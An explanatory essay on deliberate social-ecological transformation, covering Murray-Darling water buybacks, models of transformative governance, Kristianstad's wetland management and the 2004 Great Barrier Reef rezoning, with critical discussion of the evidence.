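The Murray-Darling Basin Plan of 2012 limits how much water people may take from the rivers, and the federal government buys entitlements from irrigators to help meet the limits. It stopped these buybacks in 2015 but has since resumed them. The Narrandera Argus article *RAMJO says $430 million water buyback shows Basin communities being ignored* reports one purchase of almost 86 gigaliters for more than A$430 million, or about A$5 million per gigaliter.

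The government may buy more water. In October 2026 the authority that runs the plan published a draft assessment that found a 265-gigaliter shortfall in projects meant to achieve the plan's environmental goals with less water. Beef Central's *Victorian Farmers call for Govt to rule out further water buybacks* (2026) reports that the state's farm lobby wants the government to promise not to buy more. Crosby (2026), in *'Enough's enough'*, reported in December that the government would buy back another 45 gigaliters. Both figures cover the whole Murray-Darling Basin, not just the Goulburn-Broken.

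Irrigators who sell entitlements in buybacks have usually lost little or no income, although farm groups say that buybacks devastate farming regions. Sellers keep up their income by using the money to pay off debt or improve their farms. Buybacks are a greater danger to people who receive no payment, such as factory workers and the neighbors who share the cost of a channel.

The farm lobby also disputes the benefits. FreshPlaza's *VFF calls to halt water buybacks over limited gains* reports that the lobby cites official analysis in which recovering about 550 more gigaliters would slightly improve 13 of 115 environmental indicators and not improve Victorian rivers at all. This is a lobby group's reading, but the result would not be surprising on the lower Goulburn, where extra water does little for wetlands if it has to stay between the banks. The figures may therefore support flooding agreements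 as much as an end to buybacks.

The regional strategy has changed more than the farming. Earlier versions aimed to keep the region in its existing basin of attraction. The current strategy of the Goulburn Broken Catchment Management Authority lists four responses to change: persisting, adapting, adapting while preparing to transform, and transforming. It defines transformation as a change in both purpose and management. It states that the region has already crossed some tipping points, so transformation is necessary. Its examples are the decline of biodiversity and the water rights of Traditional Owners, the Aboriginal peoples of the area. Irrigated farming is not among them.

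### Adapted, shifted or transformed

Irrigated farming in the Goulburn-Broken has adapted but not transformed. The plains still produce milk and fruit with river water, and the variables of 2009 still describe them reasonably well. Under the 2014 paper's definition, a transformation would have changed both the outputs and the controlling variables. Abel and colleagues give the example of cropland becoming a solar farm. They would count a switch from orchards and dairying to irrigated annual crops only as a shift of basin, and the region as a whole has not made even that switch.

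The water market is the best argument that the catchment has changed fundamentally. Water rights were once tied to land, so almond prices didn't affect a dairy farmer's decisions about water. Farmers now decide each season whether to irrigate or sell their water, and downstream buyers, such as almond growers, largely set the price. If a system has transformed when new variables are needed to explain it, the region's water economy has arguably transformed, even though its farms have not.

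In 2009 Walker and colleagues judged that wetlands and floodplains along the Murray had probably shifted irreversibly into a different basin of attraction. The 2014 paper describes the streams, wetlands and floodplains of the Goulburn-Broken plains as probably still in transition. The closest thing to a full transformation is in the hills within reach of Melbourne, where commuters have been buying farmland for houses and smallholdings. Nobody planned this as a way to save the region, and it had little to do with salt or irrigation.

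Walker and colleagues set no date by which the old system would fail, so seventeen more years of irrigation do not refute their 2009 advice. The later claim that public spending "postponed" transformation is equally hard to test, because it is consistent with the farms surviving in any given year. A testable version would give a level and a date, for example that the region's milk production will fall below half its present volume by 2040 unless farmers find another use for the land.

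## How deliberate transformations begin

The researchers who advised the Goulburn-Broken region to consider transforming did not say what should replace irrigated farming. Case studies of other regions suggest this was a serious gap. A region in crisis rarely has time to invent an alternative, so somebody usually has to develop one beforehand.

In 2004 Per Olsson, Carl Folke and Thomas Hahn proposed a three-phase model of deliberate transformation, drawing on the management of a wetland around Kristianstad in Sweden. People prepare for change, use a *window of opportunity* to navigate the transition, and then build the resilience of the new system. A window of opportunity is a short period, often after a crisis or political change, when people can get a prepared alternative adopted.

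Research of this kind mostly concerns changes in *governance*, meaning who decides how people use land and water, and by what rules. Governance can change while the farms and fisheries stay much the same, so such a change need not be a transformation under Walker and colleagues' criterion of new state variables. In *Studying the complexity of change*, Moore, Tjornbo and colleagues (2014) count a change as a transformation only if it alters at least one social element, such as norms, rules or the distribution of power, and at least one ecological element, such as the services people get from an ecosystem. A new river committee would therefore not count if the river stayed the same. The changes must also reach more than one scale and alter the main feedbacks between people and nature.

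### What happens in each phase

*Preparing for change* is usually the work of scientists, activists, local officials and people who live off the ecosystem. They gather evidence that the present system is failing, look for allies, and try out alternatives on a small scale. Some also help to bring about the crisis they need. *A Theory of Transformative Agency in Linked Social-Ecological Systems* (Westley, Tjornbo and colleagues, 2013) describes how this happened in the Great Bear Rainforest on Canada's Pacific coast. Environmental groups had a scientific case for conserving the forest, but it made little impression on the authorities. Protesters had already fought bitter standoffs with loggers and police at Clayoquot Sound. For the central coast, campaigners turned to the foreign companies that bought the wood, which canceled several large contracts. The premier of British Columbia, who had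 called environmentalists enemies of the state, then became willing to negotiate, and so did the big timber companies.

Good preparation leaves people with a workable proposal and a coalition that wants it. Preparation often fails because it produces only a vision. Moore and colleagues observe that planning exercises tend to assume that someone will bring about the future the participants prefer, which rarely happens. Preparation can also go wrong when a powerful group leads it and overlooks what the change would do to others.

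*Navigating the transition* calls for people who can talk to several sides. In the Great Bear Rainforest, each faction at first promoted its own agenda and made little effort to understand the others. Activists then worked to bring everyone together and reduce the hostility. This led to a five-point agreement that called for managing the forests as ecosystems, protecting more land, and setting up a scientific panel with members from all the major groups. The agreement also recognized the First Nations, the Indigenous peoples of the area, as equal partners in negotiations with the government, and promised economic development that would reduce the region's dependence on logging and other extraction. Private donors, the province and the federal government contributed 120 million dollars for this development.

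By the end of this phase, one package should have money and political backing. Moore and colleagues write that groups often skip the choice among competing ideas and then spread their money and attention across too many of them. When groups do choose, people who already have power can most easily get their way.

*Building the resilience of the new system* is slower and more routine. Administrators give the new arrangement a regular budget and permanent staff, and legislators write it into law, so that it can outlast the people who started it. After a provincial election, supporters of the five-point agreement faced a long fight to turn it into law, but their new links to industry helped. Moore and colleagues add that copying a practice in more places differs from changing the higher-level rules that govern it. A method that works in one forest can spread to ten others, but changing the provincial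 rules still takes a different kind of initiative.

Campaigners may consider the job finished once officials adopt their idea, which gives opponents time to weaken it. The charismatic leaders of the earlier phases may be poor at routine administration. The new arrangement can also become a rigidity trap.

### Shadow networks

Much of the preparation happens in a *shadow network*, an informal group that develops alternatives outside the official decision process until people can use them. Its members often have official jobs. A government hydrologist, a university ecologist and a farmer may all worry about the same river, although none of their organizations is responsible for all of it. They start by exchanging data and end up discussing how to manage the river differently.

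People can discuss ideas more freely in informal groups than in their official roles. If the chief planner of a water agency proposes at a public meeting to close an irrigation channel, farmers on that channel will reasonably treat the remark as policy. In an informal group, the planner can ask what closing it would do without committing the agency, and a scientist can admit that a favorite model may be wrong.

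The same distance means the network cannot make decisions itself. Its ideas reach decision-makers when members apply them in their own jobs, when officials visit a successful trial, or when someone both sides trust takes the proposal to a minister. In Chile, as Westley and colleagues recount, a shadow network of scientists and activists developed a different way to manage coastal fishing. When the Pinochet regime ended, their framework became the starting point for a radical change from individual to community management.

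Because shadow networks are informal, their members are not elected, and outsiders may not hear of a plan until it is nearly settled. Such networks can also work against conservation, since an industry can use the same sort of quiet contacts to prepare for the repeal of an environmental law.

### Windows of opportunity

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a study of US health and transport policy, the political scientist John Kingdon explained why timing matters. He described three streams that flow largely independently.

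- The *problem stream* consists of the conditions that officials come to see as problems, often because of a disaster or a worrying statistic.
- The *policy stream* consists of proposals that specialists discuss and revise over years. Those that survive tend to be technically feasible, affordable and compatible with the specialists' values.
- The *politics stream* includes elections, changes of government, the public mood and pressure from organized groups.

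A window opens when a new problem or a political change makes officials receptive. *Policy entrepreneurs*, people who invest their time and reputation in a proposal, then try to join the three streams before the window closes. They often have the solution first and wait for a problem to attach it to.

Chile fits this account well. Overfishing of a valuable shellfish was the problem, the shadow network had a policy, and the return to elected government in 1990 changed the politics. A 1991 fisheries law let associations of small-scale fishers obtain exclusive rights to harvest stretches of the seabed.

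The long drought in the Goulburn-Broken catchment can be read as an opportunity for transformation that people used to improve irrigation instead. The problem was obvious and governments were willing to spend billions, but the proposals ready for funding were for better irrigation channels. It is impossible to know whether a worked-out alternative would have won, since irrigators would have had strong reasons to oppose it.

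Moore and colleagues note that even without a catastrophe, a report of an alarming decline in an ecosystem or a new protest campaign can be enough of a shock to make officials reconsider their laws and practices. They cite Turkey, where protests against local mining led to regulations that changed how the industry developed.

### The tasks of leadership

Researchers have many names for the people behind deliberate transformations, including champions, brokers, stewards, facilitators and visionaries. Many of these names describe separate tasks, and one person seldom does all of them well.

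Building trust usually begins with private conversations and small commitments. When the environmental groups in the Great Bear Rainforest committed to the development fund, they gave the First Nations and the province reason to believe that they cared about people's livelihoods as well as the trees.

*Making sense of events* means offering an explanation that people can act on. After three dry years, farmers may think they are in a drought they should wait out, or in a drier climate they should plan for. The rainfall records may fit both explanations, but the two lead to very different investments.

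*Brokering* connects groups that would not otherwise deal with one another, such as fishers and scientists, or a village and a ministry. In some regions, a *bridging organization* provides a permanent place for this. The Stockholm Resilience Centre recommends identifying and supporting individual brokers too, but notes that bridging sometimes works against sustainable management. A broker who introduces fishers to a new export market, for example, may speed up overfishing.

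*Securing political support* involves winning over the few people who can release money, change a law or schedule a vote. It takes bargaining skill and knowledge of the political calendar, which a trusted local ecologist may not have.

Westley and colleagues prefer the term *institutional entrepreneur* to "leader". It refers to someone who tries to change the institutions that govern a problem, and several people may share the role or pass it on. They use the term to draw attention to opportunities and resources rather than to the relation between a leader and followers.

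### Matching the strategy to the moment

The advice to build trust, form networks and seize opportunities is too general to be of much use without guidance on when to do each. Westley and colleagues try to provide that guidance by combining the adaptive cycle with a classification of opportunities by the organizational researcher Silvia Dorado.

Opportunities are *opaque* when a few organizations dominate and everyone takes the rules for granted. After a shock they become *hazy*, because the old rules have lost authority and the future is so uncertain and resources so scattered that nobody dares to commit much. They are *transparent* when there are many loosely connected organizations and the rules are firm enough to make behavior predictable but still open to change. As the new arrangement settles, opportunities become opaque again.

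| Phase of transformation | Opportunities | Strategies in Westley and colleagues | Subprocesses in Moore and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing for change | Opaque, becoming hazy | Create a disturbance or prepare for one, and gather resources | Making sense of the situation, envisioning alternatives, gathering momentum |
| Navigating the transition | Hazy, becoming transparent | Bring groups together, combine ideas and drop the weak ones | Selecting, learning, adopting |
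| Building the resilience of the new system | Transparent, becoming opaque | Attach money and political support to the chosen idea and build it into institutions | Making the practice routine, linking scales, stabilizing |

On this view, a strategy can be sound but badly timed. Campaigners who present a detailed bill just after a fishery collapses may fail because people don't yet agree on why it collapsed. If they are still holding open-ended workshops three years later, funders may already have backed a rival proposal.

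The two schemes do not match exactly. Westley and colleagues think people mostly make sense of events after the shock, when old explanations have broken down. Moore and colleagues place this in the preparation phase, but in their framework that phase follows a disruption. In the original model, people prepare before the window opens. Moore and colleagues allow the phases to overlap or change order, which is realistic but makes it hard to say what sequence would count against the model.

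### Five regions compared

*Shooting the Rapids* (Olsson, Gunderson and colleagues, 2006) compared Kristianstad with four other regions: the Goulburn-Broken catchment, the Florida Everglades, the lake country of northern Wisconsin and the Ping River basin in northern Thailand. Members of the Resilience Alliance already worked in these places, so the five were a convenience sample, but they did include regions where governance had not changed as reformers wanted.

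Kristianstad made the clearest change. In the Goulburn-Broken, salt damage led farmers and government agencies to start planning together in the 1980s, but they used it to protect irrigated farming. In the Everglades, scientists from rival agencies met informally and explored alternatives, while farmers, cities and conservationists kept fighting over water, often in court. Neither Northern Wisconsin nor the Ping basin had made a change comparable to Kristianstad's, and people in Wisconsin were still exploring possible futures.

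Olsson and colleagues credit successful change to shadow networks that had developed new ideas, and to leaders who could recognize or create a window of opportunity. These leaders worked at several levels of government, coordinated networks, explained what was happening to the ecosystem, and connected problems that different groups had treated separately.

The regions also differed in more than leadership. The Kristianstad wetlands lie mostly within one municipality, while the Everglades cover much of southern Florida and involve federal and state agencies, tribes, cities and a powerful sugar industry. Even an excellent leader would probably have found the Everglades harder to transform. Five regions are too few to separate the effect of leadership from the effects of size, money and opposition. The Everglades also had a shadow network, so such a network is evidently not enough to bring about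 a transformation.

### Testing the model

Most of the case studies behind the model began with regions that had already changed. Researchers then looked at what people there had done, and found networks and leaders. This method cannot show whether networks and leaders made change more likely.

Suppose 100 regions face a crisis, 12 of them transform, and 9 of those 12 had a shadow network. If 75 of the 100 regions had a network, then 12 percent of the regions with one transformed (9 of 75), and so did 12 percent of those without (3 of 25), so the network made no difference. If only 30 regions had a network, the rates are 30 percent and about 4 percent, so regions with a network were seven times as likely to transform. Someone who studied only the 12 successes would find 9 with a network in both cases. These numbers are invented. Researchers who study successes need the real ones, but failed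 networks are hard to count because they leave few records and few people visit them.

Hindsight distorts the other parts of the model too. People tend to call a crisis a window of opportunity only if somebody used it. Westley and colleagues claim that transformation succeeds only if people fit their actions to each phase, but this is circular if researchers judge the fit by whether the transformation succeeded.

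Interviews may also give individuals too much credit. The people still available to describe a successful change are often those who led it, and a story about a determined local official is easier to tell than one about falling timber prices. Scholars disagree about how much anyone can steer a transformation. According to Moore and colleagues, research on social movements and managed transitions suggests that people can choose an end point and work toward it. Research on social innovation suggests instead that the outcome emerges as people's actions interact with existing structures, so reformers can only influence the direction.

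Westley and colleagues say that their scheme needs empirical testing, and they suggest looking for cases where nobody took the lead, or where people used the strategies for some phases but not others. If the scheme is right, these attempts will fall short of what people wanted. Finding many that succeeded would be strong evidence against it.

Larger comparisons can reduce the problem of selection. In *Leadership, social capital and incentives promote successful fisheries* (2011), Nicolás Gutiérrez, Ray Hilborn and Omar Defeo examined 130 fisheries, of varying success, that fishers and governments managed together. Strong leadership was the attribute most closely associated with success. This only partly supports the emphasis on leaders, because the study measured how well fisheries did under shared management, not whether people had transformed them. Success may also make it easier for a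 fishery to attract and keep a good leader.

Other researchers try to start a change and study it as it happens. *Promoting agency for social-ecological transformation* (Charli-Joseph, Siqueiros-Garcia and colleagues, 2018) describes a "transformation-lab" in Xochimilco, a wetland with ancient raised fields on the southern edge of Mexico City. Researchers running such a project can record who takes part and what they hope to achieve before anyone knows the outcome, so they can document a failed attempt as fully as a successful one. But the researchers who convene a lab also become participants in the change they are studying. To separate their influence from that of local people, they would need to follow similar places without a lab over the same years.

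## How Kristianstad changed the management of its wetlands

Kristianstad, where the three-phase model originated, is a town of about 28,000 people in southern Sweden. It lies among shallow lakes and wet meadows on the lower Helge River, near the Baltic Sea. In 1989 the municipality set up a small office to coordinate the care of these wetlands, and resilience researchers have often presented the result as a success. There is good evidence that people began to manage the wetlands differently, but the evidence that wildlife benefited is mixed.

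### Meadows that depend on cattle

The river's level varies by about 1.4 meters over the year, so the meadows flood in fall and early spring and farmers can use them only in summer. *Trust-building, Knowledge Generation and Organizational Innovations* (Hahn, Olsson and colleagues, 2006) reports that in the early 2000s farmers grazed 1,100 hectares of these meadows and cut hay on another 500. SLU's *10 år som biosfärområde* (2015) explains that the winter floods fertilize the grass and that the meadows store floodwater.

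Such meadows turn into marsh or scrub if nobody grazes or mows them, so a law that only prevents building isn't enough to save them. According to Manton, Angelstam and colleagues (2016) in *Wet Grasslands as a Green Infrastructure for Ecological Sustainability*, grazing and mowing also created habitat for waders, long-legged birds such as lapwings and godwits that nest on open ground.

According to the *Ramsar Information Sheet* (Björkander and Lonnstad, 2017), Sweden listed about 8,000 hectares here in December 1974 under the Ramsar Convention, an international treaty on wetlands. The listing did not keep cattle on the land. One landowner told Hahn and colleagues about growing up beside a lake hidden by reeds. The landowner's grandfather had cut the shore with a scythe, but the father did not dare to harvest so close to the water with his machinery.

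By the 1980s, members of local associations and some people in local government thought the area's natural and cultural values were under threat. But few people appreciated how unusual the meadows were until inventories in 1989. Nature reserves covered only 182 hectares that year, and bushes and reeds had overgrown some meadows that people later restored.

### The proposal of 1989

Sven-Erik Magnusson did the most to turn this concern into a plan. Naturalists, farmers and officials were already looking after separate parts of the landscape. Magnusson started conversations among them, gathered what they knew, and combined their projects into one proposal that covered nature conservation, environmental protection, tourism, education and an outdoor museum. The proposal presented conservation as a way to develop the municipality, which gave even politicians with little interest in birds a reason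 to support it.

In 1989 Magnusson and a small group of other residents persuaded the municipality's executive board to create the Ecomuseum Kristianstads Vattenrike and hire a director. Magnusson got the job. *Vattenrike* means "water realm", but *rike* also suggests riches. The Ecomuseum was mainly an office that ran projects. Its museum was the landscape, with trails, footbridges and exhibitions built through government programs during the recession of the early 1990s.

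Magnusson had planned from the start to have UNESCO recognize the area as a *biosphere reserve*. Such a reserve is meant to show how conservation and economic development can go together, and most of it usually remains ordinary farmland, forest and towns. *Kristianstads Vattenrike Biosphere Reserve Nomination form* (Magnusson, Magntorn and colleagues, 2004) covered about 100,000 hectares, including the town and part of the sea. UNESCO approved the application in June 2005, and the Ecomuseum's office became the Biosphere Office.

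### Coordinating without authority

The Ecomuseum worked as a bridging organization, connecting farmers and local associations with each other and with the authorities that had money and legal powers. It could not make or enforce rules itself. In the early 2000s it had three core staff and about 20 projects involving some 200 people, and it cost the municipality 1.8 million kronor (about 200,000 euros) a year.

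A typical project started with an assessment of which land was most valuable for conservation. Hans Cronert, who was in charge of nature conservation, then visited the owner or tenant to look for something they both wanted. The staff sought money and expertise from higher authorities only afterward. For the flooded meadows, they chose six areas and began with one interested landowner. They encouraged the local press to report on the successes, and landowners outside the six areas then approached them.

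The staff had to wait for an opportunity to carry out some ideas. When the state offered investment grants to farmers, the staff helped one farmer apply, and the grant led to a machine that could harvest wetlands. The landowner who had grown up behind the reeds could then mow down to the water again.

The conflict over cranes shows how the office handled disputes. Cranes attract bird-watchers, but they also eat crops, and their numbers began to rise in 1997. Farmers cannot legally shoot them, so some drove around their fields chasing the birds onto other people's land. The county compensated farmers for severe damage, but this did not make them more willing to accept the cranes.

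Cronert heard about the problem early through his usual contact with farmers. In October 1997 the office met with the bird-watchers' association, and they agreed to ask people at Lake Hornborga, Sweden's best-known site for watching cranes, how they limited the damage. Magnusson and Cronert also talked to farmers one at a time before bringing the two sides together. In December they formed a Crane Group with three farmers, including the local chairman of the farmers' federation, and three bird-watchers.

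The group first had one farmer spread grain to draw the cranes away from the crops, but the cranes ignored it. The group then began putting out grain wherever the cranes had just landed, after asking the farmer. Members kept adjusting the method, and in 2002 they traveled to northern Germany to see how people there dealt with large flocks. Magnusson thought that without an early meeting, the farmers' federation would have drawn up a policy that served only its own members. Nobody can check this, but the two sides kept working together. About 12,000 people a year now visit Pulken, the main viewing site, during the crane season.

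The method made the process less open. The office did not invite every affected farmer to the first crane meetings, and Magnusson preferred to leave people with negative attitudes out of new projects until their neighbors' success had won them over. The aim was also fixed in advance. Residents could help decide how to enhance the wetlands, but they could not debate within these projects whether the municipality should put other things first. A separate consultation group, whose other members the office could not choose, advised politicians on land use.

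The office also had some power despite its lack of legal authority, because Cronert worked half-time for the county board, where he handled nature reserves. One landowner who admired him still disliked reserves, because they transfer control of the land to the county, and worried about who would succeed him. Cronert replied that voluntary agreements might not last, because farmers die or sell their land and EU farm payments run for only five years at a time. Both had a point, since a reserve still protects a meadow after the land changes hands, but the owner has to deal with whichever official takes over.

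### Attitudes, governance and wildlife

Accounts that praise Kristianstad often combine three claims: that people came to value and manage the wetlands differently, that governance was transformed, and that the ecosystem improved. Each claim needs different evidence.

Landowners cleared, fenced, grazed and mowed overgrown meadows, and this change in management is well documented. The evidence that attitudes changed is weaker. Local officials say that Kristianstad has gone from "waterlogged" to "water-rich", and Wettemark, Sykes and colleagues (2025), in *Kristianstads Vattenrike Biosphere Reserve Periodic Review 2015–2025*, offer a new hiking trail as evidence. Manton and colleagues cite a survey from the mid-2000s in which residents ranked the wetlands as the most important area to conserve, but without an earlier survey for comparison, this cannot show a change. Hahn and colleagues interviewed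 three landowners at length, all of whom were involved in the projects and had been suggested by other farmers and the office's staff. Hahn and colleagues acknowledge that their study cannot establish whether individual attitudes changed.

Governance clearly changed too, and the transformation was mainly in who worked together and toward what goal. Before 1989 nobody coordinated the separate efforts, and afterward an office reporting directly to the municipality's executive board did. But formal powers stayed where they were. Landowners still decided whether to take part, the county still created reserves, and the EU still set the conditions for farm payments. One of those conditions banned chemical fertilizer on flooded meadows, which some farmers resented because they wanted more fodder.

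The ecological record is the most disputed.

| Measure | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Nature reserves | From 182 hectares in 1989 to over 3,500 in 2004 | Hahn and colleagues |
| New nature reserves | Eleven, covering almost 830 hectares, between 2015 and 2025 | Wettemark and colleagues |
| Wetlands built or restored | 185 hectares between 2015 and 2025 | Wettemark and colleagues |
| Lakes, streams and other water bodies in good status | From 20 percent in 2015 to 35 percent (11 of 31) in 2025 | Wettemark and colleagues |
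| Breeding waders | Up 59 percent over seven years, followed by a decline | Manton and colleagues |
| Common club-rush, a tall lake plant | Extensive in 2002, later gone | Björkander and Lonnstad |

Counts of reserves and restored wetlands record only what people did, so the effect on the ecosystem has to be judged from data on water, birds and plants. Water quality has improved, and the target is for all 31 water bodies to reach good status by 2033. Waders did well at first, but by the mid-2010s dunlin had stopped breeding in the area, ruff bred only occasionally, and black-tailed godwits were declining. Björkander and Lonnstad, who worked for the county board and Sweden's environmental agency, classed the changes since 2002 as negative, significant and caused by people. They suspected that a fast-growing population of greylag geese was partly responsible for the loss of waders, because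 the geese graze the meadows heavily. The wetlands are still important for other birds, and about 35,000 waterbirds were counted there in 2009.

Manton and colleagues examined a different cause, predators, by comparing Kristianstad with Östergötland, a region farther north where wader numbers on managed meadows were stable. In 2013 they placed 100 artificial nests, each with two chicken eggs, in each landscape, half on wet grassland and half on farm fields. Within ten days, an average of 95 percent of the nests in Kristianstad had lost or damaged eggs, compared with 36 percent in Östergötland. The ratio of crows and related birds to waders was three times as high in Kristianstad. That ratio would rise as waders disappeared even if the number of crows stayed the same, but separate counts also found more crows on and around Kristianstad's meadows.

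The experiment doesn't show how many real nests fail, because waders chase predators away and no birds defended the chicken eggs. Cattle trampled some of the nests, and the cause of most losses was unknown. The experiment does suggest that restoring a meadow is not enough if the surrounding land feeds large numbers of crows and foxes. Conservation aims can also conflict. People in Kristianstad encouraged peregrine falcons to breed on the town's water tower, less than a kilometer from one of the main godwit meadows, and the remains of five godwits were later found in the falcons' nest box.

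Kristianstad might have lost its waders sooner without the office, because the numbers of ten wader species fell across southern Sweden by an average of 3.5 percent a year between 1998 and 2012. But numbers in Östergötland stayed stable, so the decline was not inevitable. Manton and colleagues conclude that Kristianstad's widely praised governance had not maintained viable wader populations.

The decline in waders seems to conflict with Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Five factors for successful management of natural capital* (2015). It summarizes a study of Kristianstad and two other places, which found that partnerships connected by bridging organizations have positive effects on nature overall. Both findings could be true, since flood storage, recreation and water quality can improve while waders decline. But the overall finding would then obscure the decline of the birds for which people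 had restored many of the meadows.

The most recent evaluation, from 2025, is favorable, but the Biosphere Office wrote it and the municipality approved it. UNESCO uses these reviews, which take place every ten years, to decide whether an area may keep its designation, according to the Kristianstads Vattenrike website. In the foreword, Lisen Schultz, a deputy director of the Stockholm Resilience Centre who has long studied the area, lists black-tailed godwits among the species whose conditions have improved, though this does not necessarily mean that their numbers have grown.

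### New governance for an old landscape

The wetland did not transform by the 2004 criterion, which requires new state variables. Its variables are still water levels, meadows, cattle and birds, and the office's purpose was to keep it that way. People transformed the wetland's governance so that the landscape could persist. The Zimbabwean ranchers used transformation very differently when they replaced their cattle with wildlife.

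Tourism could complicate this conclusion. Kristianstads Vattenrike (2026) counted 93,997 visitors to its visitor center in 2025, and any explanation of the area's present economy has to include them. Farmers' motives have also changed. Earlier generations cut the hay because they needed it, whereas grazing and mowing now depend heavily on EU payments. If the system's identity includes motives and income, it has arguably changed more than it appears to have.

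The verdict also depends on which losses count. If residents had defined the wetland's identity in 1989 to include breeding dunlin and beds of club-rush, part of that identity would now be missing, and the new governance would have failed to preserve some of what people created it to protect.

### After the founders

The early Ecomuseum depended heavily on Magnusson. He chose whom to invite and resisted several proposals to put the office under an ordinary municipal department, which would have added a manager between him and his contacts. He knew the Ecomuseum could continue only as long as people in the municipality liked its work. Reserves and international titles were partly a precaution against future politicians who cared less about wetlands.

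The precautions seem to have worked. Magnusson did not co-write the 2015 review, *Vattenriket 10 år som biosfärområde* (Wettemark, Källén and colleagues, 2015). Cronert did, but he is not listed as a co-author in the 2025 review. Karin Magntorn, who helped found the area's nature school, contributed to both, so the staff changed gradually. The office also kept its direct link to the municipality's leadership, as a separate unit within the Municipal Executive Office (Kristianstads Vattenrike, 2020).

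The office's budget is now 17.8 million kronor a year, including the visitor center, and almost all of it comes from the municipality. It has grown 14 percent since 2015, less than Swedish inflation over the same decade. The office has also won more than 87 million kronor in outside grants since 2005, but these pay for particular projects and end with them. A hostile municipal council could therefore still do the office great harm.

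Other Swedish and European institutions supplied much of what the office had to offer. The county compensated farmers for crane damage, and EU payments made it affordable to graze wet meadows. Swedish municipalities also plan land use and own a lot of land. A town elsewhere that copied the office without this support would have much less to offer farmers.

Even with this support, a municipal office can do little about causes outside the municipality, which covers less than a quarter of the Helge River's catchment. It can persuade a local farmer to mow a meadow, but much of the water that floods the meadow comes from land upstream.

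## The 2004 rezoning of the Great Barrier Reef Marine Park

The Great Barrier Reef Marine Park Authority (GBRMPA), an Australian federal agency, makes the rules for a stretch of sea almost as large as California, unlike the office in Kristianstad, which had no power to make rules and worked by persuasion. In July 2004 it raised the share of the park closed to fishing from about 5 percent to 33 percent. Fish numbers soon increased in many of the closed areas. But the Authority could not control the water temperature, and marine heatwaves have since done some of the worst damage on record.

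### What changed in law

The Australian parliament created the park in 1975, after public concern about oil drilling, mining and outbreaks of coral-eating starfish. The Great Barrier Reef Marine Park Authority first zoned it, one section at a time, between 1983 and 1988 (Olsson, Folke and Hughes, 2008, *Navigating the transition to ecosystem-based management of the Great Barrier Reef, Australia*). The early closures mostly covered coral reefs in the remote far north, because people considered reefs the most important habitat. Reefs make up only 6 percent of the park, and the seagrass beds, deep shoals and muddy seafloor around them had little protection.

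In 1998 the Authority started the Representative Areas Program, which aimed to protect examples of every habitat. Scientists used about 40 data sets to divide the park into 70 *bioregions*, 30 of them reef and 40 non-reef. The new plan had to close at least 20 percent of each bioregion, so planners could not reach a high total by closing only water that nobody fished.

*Adaptive management of the Great Barrier Reef* (McCook, Ayling and colleagues, 2010) reports how the share of the park in each kind of zone changed.

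| Zone | Main rule | Share before | Share from 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Use | Trawling and large gill nets allowed | 77.9% | 33.8% |
| Habitat Protection | No trawling, but large gill nets allowed | 15.2% | 28.2% |
| Conservation Park | Limited fishing only | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| Buffer | Only trolling for open-water fish | 0.1% | 2.9% |
| Marine National Park (*no-take*) | No fishing or collecting without permission | 4.6% | 33.3% |
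| Preservation (*no-entry*) | No access without permission | 0.1% | 0.2% |

The no-take figure drew most of the attention, but the plan also banned trawling in two-thirds of the park, up from about a fifth.

The law required two rounds of public consultation. The first began in May 2002, before there was a draft, and brought in 10,190 written submissions. The second, on the draft plan, brought in another 21,500. In *Effective public participation is fundamental for marine conservation*, Jon Day calls the program the most comprehensive process of community involvement on any environmental issue in Australia up to that time.

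The government submitted the revised plan to parliament in December 2003. Either house had 15 sitting days to reject it, and it became law on 1 July 2004.

### How the Authority won approval

Olsson, Folke and Hughes studied documents going back to 1975 and interviewed 22 people involved in the rezoning. In their account, the idea started with a small, underfunded group inside the Authority. The two executive directors then set up a forum of senior managers and four regional teams, and by the early 2000s almost the whole agency was working on the plan. The agency got no extra money, so staff had to stop doing many other things.

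Many Australians still thought of the reef as pristine. The Great Barrier Reef Marine Park Authority (GBRMPA) hired a communications specialist, who ran a "reef under pressure" campaign with posters, leaflets and television advertisements in which well-known local people called for change. In its own account, GBRMPA attributes the rezoning's success partly to staff explaining the problem before they discussed the solution. GBRMPA also paid pollsters to track public opinion and used the results to press politicians.

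Rumors about closures near particular towns brought large, angry crowds to some meetings. For its own events, the Authority held several hundred small information sessions instead of big public meetings, which a few loud people could dominate. Staff could answer more people this way, and opponents had fewer chances to find out how many others agreed with them.

The last task was to win political support. David Kemp, who became environment minister in 2002, wanted to know whether the science was sound and whether the Authority could handle the consultation. Its chair, Virginia Chadwick, convinced him after several meetings. She had also worked out from the parliamentary calendar that if the plan missed the Christmas break, its 15 sitting days would end in October or November, in the middle of a federal election. The window of opportunity therefore had a known closing date, which is unusual,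 and senior staff flew to Canberra repeatedly to brief members of parliament before then.

The interviewers asked people to name the key individuals, so this history may overstate the role of leaders. Olsson and colleagues also mention that support for conserving the reef was overwhelming from the start, an advantage most reformers lack.

The history also shows how a crisis can become linked to a remedy for a different problem. Unusually warm water bleached coral across large parts of the reef in the summer of 1997–98, and Olsson and colleagues call this a "rude wake-up call" to the dangers of warming. Specialists had a measure ready, which was to close areas to fishing.

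### Fish inside and outside the closed zones

The best evidence of the rezoning's effects concerns coral trout, the main target of line fishing on the reef. Under the monitoring plan, divers counted and measured the fish on no-take reefs and on paired reefs that stayed open to fishing. Along about 1,000 kilometers of coast, McCook and colleagues found larger trout, and up to twice as many, on many of the no-take reefs. On inshore reefs, the weight of trout per unit area doubled within two years.

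Closed reefs can also end up with more fish than open ones because displaced boats move to the open reefs and deplete them. This mostly did not happen inshore, where divers had counted fish before the closures. Coral trout increased on the closed reefs and declined little on the open ones. The offshore reefs had no such earlier counts. Governments also changed other fishing rules in the same period.

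Shark numbers differ even more between zones. Gray reef sharks were about eight times as abundant on no-entry reefs as on fished reefs in the central Great Barrier Reef, and up to 30 times as abundant in the north. These figures come from zones that existed before 1992, so they provide little evidence about the effects of the 2004 plan. *Quantifying Shark Distribution Patterns and Species-Habitat Associations* compares numbers over the years after the rezoning and reports an increase in gray reef sharks, a smaller increase in whitetip reef sharks, and no change in a third species that seems less attached to particular reefs.

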